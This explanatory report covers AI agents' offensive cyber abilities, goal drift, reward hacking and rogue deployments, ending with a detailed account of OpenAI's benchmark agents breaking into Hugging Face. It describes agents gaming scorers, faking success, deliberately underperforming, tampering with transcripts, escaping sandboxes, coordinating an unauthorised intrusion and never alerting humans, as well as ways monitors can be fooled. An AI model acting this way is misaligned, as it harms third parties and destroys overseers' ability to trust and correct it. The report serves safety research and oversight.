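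AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. It described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test doesn't show the limit of a model's ability.

The largest gap in the Zero Energy test is that it had no security team, so it did not measure how well an agent evades detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, compared that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on three skills. Evading detection was the only one that barely improved, with success going from 51% to 52%. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws. It is still unknown whether results from simulated networks carry over to defended ones.

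Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Irregular's and AISI's findings are compatible if "hardened" targets vary in difficulty. A network that follows standard good practice, as Zero Energy does, is harder to attack than most but probably easier than the best-protected targets.

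### How fast cyber tasks are getting longer

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber work, using a separate set of smaller, self-contained tasks and a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months for models since late 2024, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year.

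Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an estimated horizon of 16 minutes. At the February rate, the horizon would take about 23 months, or almost five doublings, to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. But well under a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

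Six tasks is a very small sample, and AISI had only a handful of human timings for them. Across the whole set, it timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The trend does not depend on any one model, since the February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out.

The horizons also depend on AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). AISI allowed up to 100 million on its earlier cyber ranges. The lower limit keeps results comparable over time, but the resulting horizons understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

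Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, independently estimated the trend using METR's method and ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's article *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With a limit of two million tokens, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about three hours, a quarter of METR's estimate for the same model on a set of mostly software tasks. Researchers therefore agree fairly well on the pace of growth, but a claim like "this model can do three hours of hacking" means little unless the tasks and token limit are also given.

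### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, in a spying campaign it detected in September. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work.

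People chose the targets and, by Anthropic's estimate, stepped in at four to six important points in each operation. For example, they decided when to move from scouting to breaking in and what data to take. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes how the hackers' software split the rest of the work into thousands of small jobs that each looked like routine security testing. The hackers also told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm. A state-sponsored group presumably had skilled hackers already, so the agent probably helped mainly by increasing the scale of the attacks.

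Outside experts doubted parts of Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained that it included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could use to check for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Other critics pointed to how few break-ins succeeded and to the hackers' reliance on ordinary, publicly available tools.

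The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because an agent that makes thousands of requests will do most of the work if each action counts equally, even when people make every important decision. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings and gave login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. The campaign is good evidence that an agent could take over much of the routine labour of an attack in 2025, but much weaker evidence that it could have managed without people. The later result on Zero Energy suggests that newer models need far less help, at least in a simulation. OpenAI's agents provided evidence from outside a simulation when they attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026 without any person ordering it.

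### What stands in an attacker's way

Safeguards that judge each request separately work poorly against an attack split into harmless-looking requests. OpenAI says it has improved how its safeguards handle information from across a user's conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to stop a model from refusing), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

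An attacker can reword a refused request and try again. If each wording independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of twenty would succeed about 83% of the time. But a long attack needs many such successes, and repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice and close the account. The refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show how well the safeguards would stop a patient attacker.

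Some attackers avoid those safeguards. The NCSC has reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the attackers combine free hacking software, made for testing defences, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. One of these packages was reportedly behind an October incident at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using it.

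The NCSC found that the agents worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively and learned instantly from their failures. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and their noisy activity made them easy to detect. That fits Irregular's finding that evasion lagged behind other skills. The NCSC warned that future attack software might put more emphasis on stealth.

AI-assisted attacks can become more common without an increase in attacks overall, because some attackers may be switching tools. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), a September report, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts still had not seen flaws being exploited as fast as they were being found, though NCSC chief Richard Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in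 incidents. So far, there is stronger evidence that attackers have changed their methods than that total damage has jumped.

Agents may also let more people carry out attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which one model built on another model's progress against the same target, saving time and money. If defenders only partly repair a system after a break-in, the next attacker may have much less left to do.

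### The same skills in defence

Defenders can use agents to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Sceptics suspected Anthropic was exaggerating the danger, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on many cyber benchmarks. Those results weaken the claim that Mythos is unique more than the claim that its skills are real. Two models have since solved a much harder cyber range.

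By November 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Horne said AI was helping people find and repair flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

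Defenders can also use agents to imitate attacks. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory worked with Anthropic on a system in which Claude reproduces complex attacks so that researchers can develop defenses. The AFCEA article *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* describes the system as much faster and cheaper than earlier methods. The laboratory hopes eventually to publish it for others to use.

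Attackers keep an advantage despite these defensive uses. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has written a fix, checked that it breaks nothing else and installed it on the affected machines. An attacker needs only one machine without the fix. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI will favour attackers at least in the short term, because defensive systems that act on their own aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

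Chismon's argument is about how quickly organisations can safely adopt AI, so the balance could shift as defensive tools improve. The NCSC also says that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. But after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in AI had changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

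### Why biological and physical attacks gain less

An agent that can work alone on a computer for days can finish most of a cyberattack, but only part of a biological or physical attack. For the latter, it might read research, make plans or write software, but somebody would still have to obtain materials, use equipment and do work that depends on practical experience. Feedback is also slower, because a laboratory experiment can take days or weeks, while an agent may test hundreds of ideas against a computer in an afternoon. A failed experiment also may not show what went wrong.

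This contrast could weaken if beginners working with agents completed safe, comparable laboratory tasks far more often in controlled trials than beginners without them. It could also weaken if there were evidence that agents can run long series of experiments in automated laboratories with little human help. Good scores on written biology questions would be weaker evidence, since they measure knowledge rather than success in practical work.

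Cyberattacks can also cause physical harm by disrupting the systems that run power stations, water supplies or factories. In November 2026, the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The three successful runs on Cooling Tower suggest that models are gaining some of the relevant skills, although that range had no active defenders. Such attacks need no laboratory, so agents that can work alone for longer on computers could increase the risk without any advance in robotics or biology.

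## Do agents misbehave on long tasks without being told to?

When no attacker is directing an agent, any harm has to come from the agent's own behaviour, and the length of a task could affect that in several ways. An agent that makes mistakes at a steady rate will make more of them on a longer task, so it has more chances to do damage. An agent might also get worse as a run goes on, for instance by paying less attention to its original instructions. Or long tasks might tend to be hard ones, on which agents fail or cheat however long they have been running. The right remedy depends on the cause. Restarting an agent every hour might help if it strays over time, but won't stop it cheating on a task it cannot do.

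### Straying from the original goal

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured it in a simulated investment fund in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). The agent traded stocks every quarter and had one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each stock suited either that goal or the rival goal of maximising profit, so the researchers could judge the agent by its purchases without relying on its own account. Their drift score is the fall in the share of the budget spent on stocks that suit the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. If that share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

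The pressure came from news stories about more successful competitors and emails from unhappy investors, none of which directly told the agent to change its goal. The researchers tested four models from 2024 over 30 quarters. Agents simply told to maximise profits ended with drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those simply told to minimise emissions ended between 0.25 and 0.37. The drift nearly disappeared when the instructions included two more sentences telling the agent to pursue only its own goal and completely ignore the other.

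In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. All four models had more trouble returning after a longer profit phase, but how much more varied widely. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, even with more than 90,000 tokens of history. In the hardest conditions, though, it sometimes failed to sell a few of its old stocks.

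Length alone did not seem to cause the drift. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was much lower on nearly every measure. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift rose with the number of replaced replies. The most likely explanation is that agents copy the pattern of behaviour in their own history. Arike and colleagues call the evidence for this only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

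*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original pressure, none of them drifted over 30 quarters, apart from small fluctuations. Each model then took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, and received that agent's full message history. Several models continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the inherited history included a 32-quarter detour to another goal, only GPT-5.1 did so.

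Many of the models that failed this harder test had identified the right goal. They put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they already held. An agent that behaved the same way on a software project might write sound new code but leave earlier damage in place.

Inherited drift matters most for very long projects, if developers split them among many agents that keep records for one another, as Cotra has suggested they might. A strong agent could then inherit a weaker one's mistakes along with its notes. The evidence is still thin. Each condition in the trading simulation had only ten runs, the models are about a year old, and the effect varied widely in a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room.

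When an agent drifts from its goal, accidents become more likely, but deliberate harm becomes harder because a long attack or a hidden plan requires the agent to keep pursuing the same aim. Menon and colleagues note that agents with firmer goals don't have this limitation. Reducing drift therefore improves safety only if the agent's goal is acceptable.

### Inconsistent failures and consistent ones

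An agent that fails a long task may have worked steadily towards the wrong thing, or it may have made a series of unrelated mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested which kind of failure becomes more common as tasks get longer. They generally ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

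For programming tasks, they calculated the error from the automated tests that the agent's code failed. Suppose a task has a single test, which the agent passes with probability p. Then

error = 1 − p
bias² = (1 − p)²
variance = p(1 − p)

For a single test, dividing variance by error gives p, so the incoherence equals the success rate. An agent that always fails has an incoherence of 0, and one that passes nine times in ten has 0.9.

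Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models were all more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer. The three commercial models were also more incoherent on programming tasks that took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, the researchers compared runs on the same question. The longer runs were more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones.

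Even that comparison doesn't prove that length causes incoherence, because a model that is unsure of its answer may both write more and vary more. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long runs may therefore be more a result of the model's difficulty with a task than a cause of its incoherence. Greater ability didn't reliably reduce incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more so, and perhaps less, on the hardest.

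Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. An AI that Andon Labs put in charge of a shop in San Francisco made mistakes of the accidental kind. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. It is hard to think of a goal that would explain both errors. A human manager who had to approve orders and staff schedules would probably have caught them.

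Averaging ten answers to the same question cuts the variance to about a tenth. That works for an exam, but an agent can't average ten attempts at an action it can't undo.

The measure is weaker evidence about goals than the conclusion suggests, because bias includes lack of skill. GPT-5, for example, consistently failed about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. If those tasks were beyond it, variance made up at most about 17% of its total error on tasks of that length. By the standard of *The Hot Mess of AI*, those failures were highly coherent, but GPT-5 probably just couldn't do the tasks. Incoherence is also a proportion of total error, so it can rise while the number of errors falls.

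Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation. They believe that the training objective on their tasks closely matched what people wanted. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error would come to make up most of the error as models improve. Long programming jobs are a likely place for this, because developers often reward an agent for passing tests when they want a working program.

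### Passing the tests without doing the job

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when automated tests are the only check on a large programming job. Their 30 tasks ranged from a program of about 1,500 lines for reading data files to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent could see one set of tests, each covering a single feature. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The difference between the two pass rates shows how much the visible tests overstated the program's quality.

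Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the size of the program. But the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test pass rates, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, however, and some small programs also had awkward interactions between features.

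Most of the gap between visible and hidden test scores came from programs whose parts did not work together, though Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. One database program could join tables, group rows and filter results separately but failed when a single query needed all three. It passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had not set out to deceive anyone, but the user would have received a faulty program with a perfect test report.

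Deliberate exploits were rare, but one was extreme. An agent assigned to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, instead stored the expected answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search program around the agent discarded the real compiler because the table had a higher visible score, so the outcome was partly due to how people had set up the job.

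Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but more demanding tests widened it on the compiler task by 25 points. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, but none eliminated them.

In other cases, agents clearly cheated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews this evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. One study in the review found that the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes.

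Published rates of cheating vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In the table below, the data for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and the real coding sessions come from Rogero, and the data for GPT-5.5 come from 80,000 Hours. The figure for METR's longest tasks comes from *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article about METR's findings.

| Setting | What the figure counts | Rate |
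| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilding programs without their source code | Attempts in which it tried to reward hack | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks | Successes that retrieved a known solution | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 on an impossible programming task | Runs that falsely reported success | 29% |
| Agents on METR's longest tasks | Apparent successes that involved cheating | At least 16% |
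| Coding agents working for real users | Sessions with flagrant or highly consequential cheating | Nearly 2% |

The highest rates come from tests, several of them very hard or impossible, and the lowest from everyday use. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's figures are much higher than those in companies' own reports because cheating becomes common only when a task is extremely difficult. Longer tasks are more likely to be that difficult. They also produce more work than anyone can easily check, so cheating is more likely to go unnoticed.

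Asking agents not to cheat has had little effect. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% both with the original instructions and after the researchers added "Please do not cheat." It was 95% when they asked agents to use only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. None of the wordings brought it below 70%.

The behaviour persists partly because training strengthens whatever produces a high score, even when the model has only appeared to solve the task. It may also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. Rogero describes an Anthropic study in which models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this effect, but researchers poorly understand why, and the method has gaps.

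Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. *SpecBench* found less reward hacking in stronger models, while the programming company Cursor found that stronger models generally did more of it, except for OpenAI's GPT models. But they tested different behaviour. Most of the failures in *SpecBench* were programs whose parts were badly connected, while Cursor was looking for copied solutions. Both findings could be true, because a model may get better at building large programs and at finding solutions to copy.

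### Agents inside the companies that build them

AI companies give their own agents broad access to code and computing power, sometimes before the public knows the underlying model exists. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The terms of the assessment let each company withdraw or withhold non-public information. METR examined whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment could withstand efforts to find it and shut it down.

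The assessment considers means, motive and opportunity, as does the argument about serious harm in general. On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. Examples include rebuilding an existing program, finding security flaws and making code run faster. The agents were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

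Opus 4.7 showed the same weakness in a test of making money. With $5,000 and four days of internet access, it earned nothing in any of four runs. In another test, Anthropic's best internal models tried to tell 16 effective plans for evading the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones, and did about as well as chance. Guessing would usually get between 11 and 21 of the 32 right, so the test is too small to rule out a little skill, but it suggests the models were far from expert.

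Poor strategy is a bigger obstacle to keeping a rogue deployment going than to starting one. To last for weeks, the agents would have to avoid any serious mistake while several separate records of their activity accumulated. If they had a 90% chance of escaping notice each day, they would have about a 48% chance of lasting a week (0.9^7) and a 4% chance of lasting a month (0.9^30). They would also get little of the quick, safe feedback that helps agents with programming, since a failed attempt to hide could end the deployment.

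*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes 44 incidents that provide evidence about agents' motives. They came from companies' public reports, private disclosures to METR and METR's own tests. METR rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's limits and on what it did to avoid detection. The incidents don't show how often agents misbehave, because there is no matching count of runs without incidents.

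One model facing a hard puzzle tricked the program that checked its answer and designed the exploit to erase itself afterwards. Another model obtained the answer key to its task and deliberately made its answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might give it away. Opus 4.6 was once told to use a particular AI model, but the account had run out of credit. It noted in its reasoning that the scoring program checked only the output, so it found a free model online instead.

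The last case suggests that an agent might start a rogue deployment just to finish a hard task, without any wish for freedom or power. Agents often have a limited computing budget, and extra computing power makes hard tasks easier to finish. 80,000 Hours considers this the main reason that models in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment. The motive would normally end when the task does, and a company could reduce it by changing what it rewards in training.

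METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond their limits in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This is some evidence that agents were not doing so, since METR had private information from four leading developers. However, METR could only know about behaviour that somebody had noticed and reported, and the most worrying agents would be the hardest to notice.

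Agents often have the opportunity to misbehave, because employees at technology companies commonly let them use all of the employees' own permissions without asking for approval at each step. An agent can then do almost anything the employee can, including starting new computing jobs. Some barriers remain. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to a model's weights, according to 80,000 Hours.

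The most advanced models still needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so reading it was likely to reveal a complicated plan. METR found that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that their quality varied and they could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors from inside the company found weaknesses, but METR judged that the models of the time would find them very hard to exploit.

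METR concluded that internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR thought the agents could not hide a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR was judging what agents could do, and did not report that any had started such a deployment.

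When METR judged robustness, it assumed that companies would look for a problem and respond to it. A small deployment that nobody was looking for could still have done some damage before anyone found it.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software like a person and obscures more important issues. This is a fair criticism of many headlines, but METR's definition depends only on what people know about and have permitted, not on the agent's intentions. An agent that secretly started a second copy of itself to finish a spreadsheet would qualify. The definition therefore covers both trivial and dangerous cases, and the size and robustness of a deployment matter more than whether it is called rogue.

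### Developments since March 2026

In its May report, METR said it expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months. In November, Kinniment and colleagues said that agents were improving rapidly in the abilities relevant to AI research and that these abilities were getting harder to measure. But a robust rogue deployment takes more than skill at research or programming, and METR had found agents weakest at strategy and stealth.

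Agents also continued to exceed their limits. Techdirt counted three major incidents by early September in which agents had escaped their sandboxes, the closed computing environments meant to contain them. One was July's attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents were apparently trying to cheat on a test. Stokel-Walker reported in August, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. These cases fit METR's finding that agents overreach, but they don't show whether an agent could keep a hidden deployment running while a company searched for it.

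METR had tentatively planned to repeat the four-company assessment in late 2026. Its guide, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, lists a second exercise from August to October, but by early December METR does not appear to have published a second report on rogue deployments. It has published narrower reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight.

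METR had much more access for its November review of the risks from automating AI research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

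## What happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and the agents attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on the benchmark.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report, which it summarised in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). These three researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

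### A test with unsolvable tasks

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden flag. The instructions said that agents using any other method would fail. But some of the flaws can't be used to retrieve the flag, so those tasks have no legitimate solution. The benchmark's makers put the share of such tasks at 30 to 40%. OpenAI found only 198 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. If the makers are right, some of the recorded solutions must have used another method.

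OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough for several days of work. Each was supposed to work in a sandbox, with no internet access and no contact with the others. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

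### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, when an agent in training couldn't find a file it needed and left a message asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the messages and began to reply. In early July, heavy agent activity disabled the internal software service where they kept these messages. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

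A new message board appeared the next day. An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same service, and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents needed only four hours to develop a universal cheat. They had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so an agent could produce the right one without solving its task. But they believed the automated scorer would reject a flag obtained this way, so they began several projects to fool it.

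One of those projects led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of others dropped their own projects to join in, and that afternoon one of them ran its own commands on a server. About 700 agents took part in total, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

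In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took some private data and many credentials. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never reached a product.

Shortly after 1:30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators' software had ranked as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why they stopped. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later.

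OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. Some of the agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's own research systems, where they gained administrator control of a group of servers on 19 July. This activity set off an alert, and the next day OpenAI connected it to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, so that they could make a cheat look legitimate. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. But they already had a way to produce the answers. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also examine the record of their actions, and they expected it to fail any agent that hadn't used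 the intended flaw. They hoped that Hugging Face's systems contained the scorer's code or records of earlier runs.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The evidence about motives comes from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators used AI to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, and 21 in helping other agents. When it picked one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting in detail and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI still describes looking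 up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident.

The difference between these motives matters for oversight because an agent looking for an answer can stop once it has found one, but an agent trying to fool a scorer has a reason to tamper with records that people also rely on. Agents had altered what was recorded in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators reviewed (about 7%), making those transcripts false in places. All the alterations they found were small, fairly obvious tests. When the agents reasoned about tampering, they focused on the automated scorer and rarely discussed hiding from people.

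Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but this seldom stopped them. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the hesitating agent took as authorisation.

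A few agents refused to take part. Others took part but kept some limits. One asked on the message board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to do it, while others raised their concerns on the message board instead.

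### What long autonomy contributed

Persistence on impossible tasks was the clearest contributor. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If agents discussed N different tasks, the chance that any given task came up was

unsolved tasks: 0.93N / 198
all other tasks: 0.07N / 700

The first number is about 47 times the second, whatever N is. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had more reasoning effort available. These two findings are hard to separate, because an agent stops when it solves its task but keeps going until its budget runs out if the task is impossible. Letting agents report a broken task and stop might therefore have prevented much of the activity without reducing their budgets.

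Most agents never joined the board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% joined. But most of those that did went on to attack Hugging Face. A safety test of a few hundred agents working separately could easily have missed this behaviour, because it depended on rare discoveries that then spread to many other agents.

Agents also passed work to one another, so projects could outlast a single run. About ten hours after the board began, PHASEONE10841 met a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent its notes to the new agent, which then gave other agents hundreds of assignments. When the investigators picked 30 agents at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the new agent.

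The effort to learn about the scorer shows how this worked. An agent proposed a method on 9 July, and several others tried it that day with little result. The coordinator later revived the project and appointed new leaders. They recruited agents to run experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, choosing agents near the end of their budgets. On 11 July, one of these experiments revealed part of the command that started the scorer. METR's time horizon would not capture a project like this, because it measures what one agent can do alone.

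It's less clear how much the teamwork achieved. Agents overwrote one another's work and spread false theories, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer in the week the investigators examined. A single agent made the two discoveries that made it possible to get into Hugging Face, which were the credentials and the ability to read files. The board mattered more for prompting that agent to look and for letting hundreds of others use what it found.

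The third contributor was the lack of effective human review. People at OpenAI did see parts of the problem, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
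| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network, which staff traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | An outage, then signs that someone had taken administrator control of the software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

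No warning led anyone to intervene between 8 and 19 July. Less than three days passed between the first request for help and the first command on a Hugging Face server, so someone reviewing the agents' activity daily would have had about two chances to stop the attack. But the reviewer would have had to understand what the agents were doing, and the staff who let the June test continue apparently did not.

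OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many agents, but it did not use them in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

### How close was this to an AI takeover?

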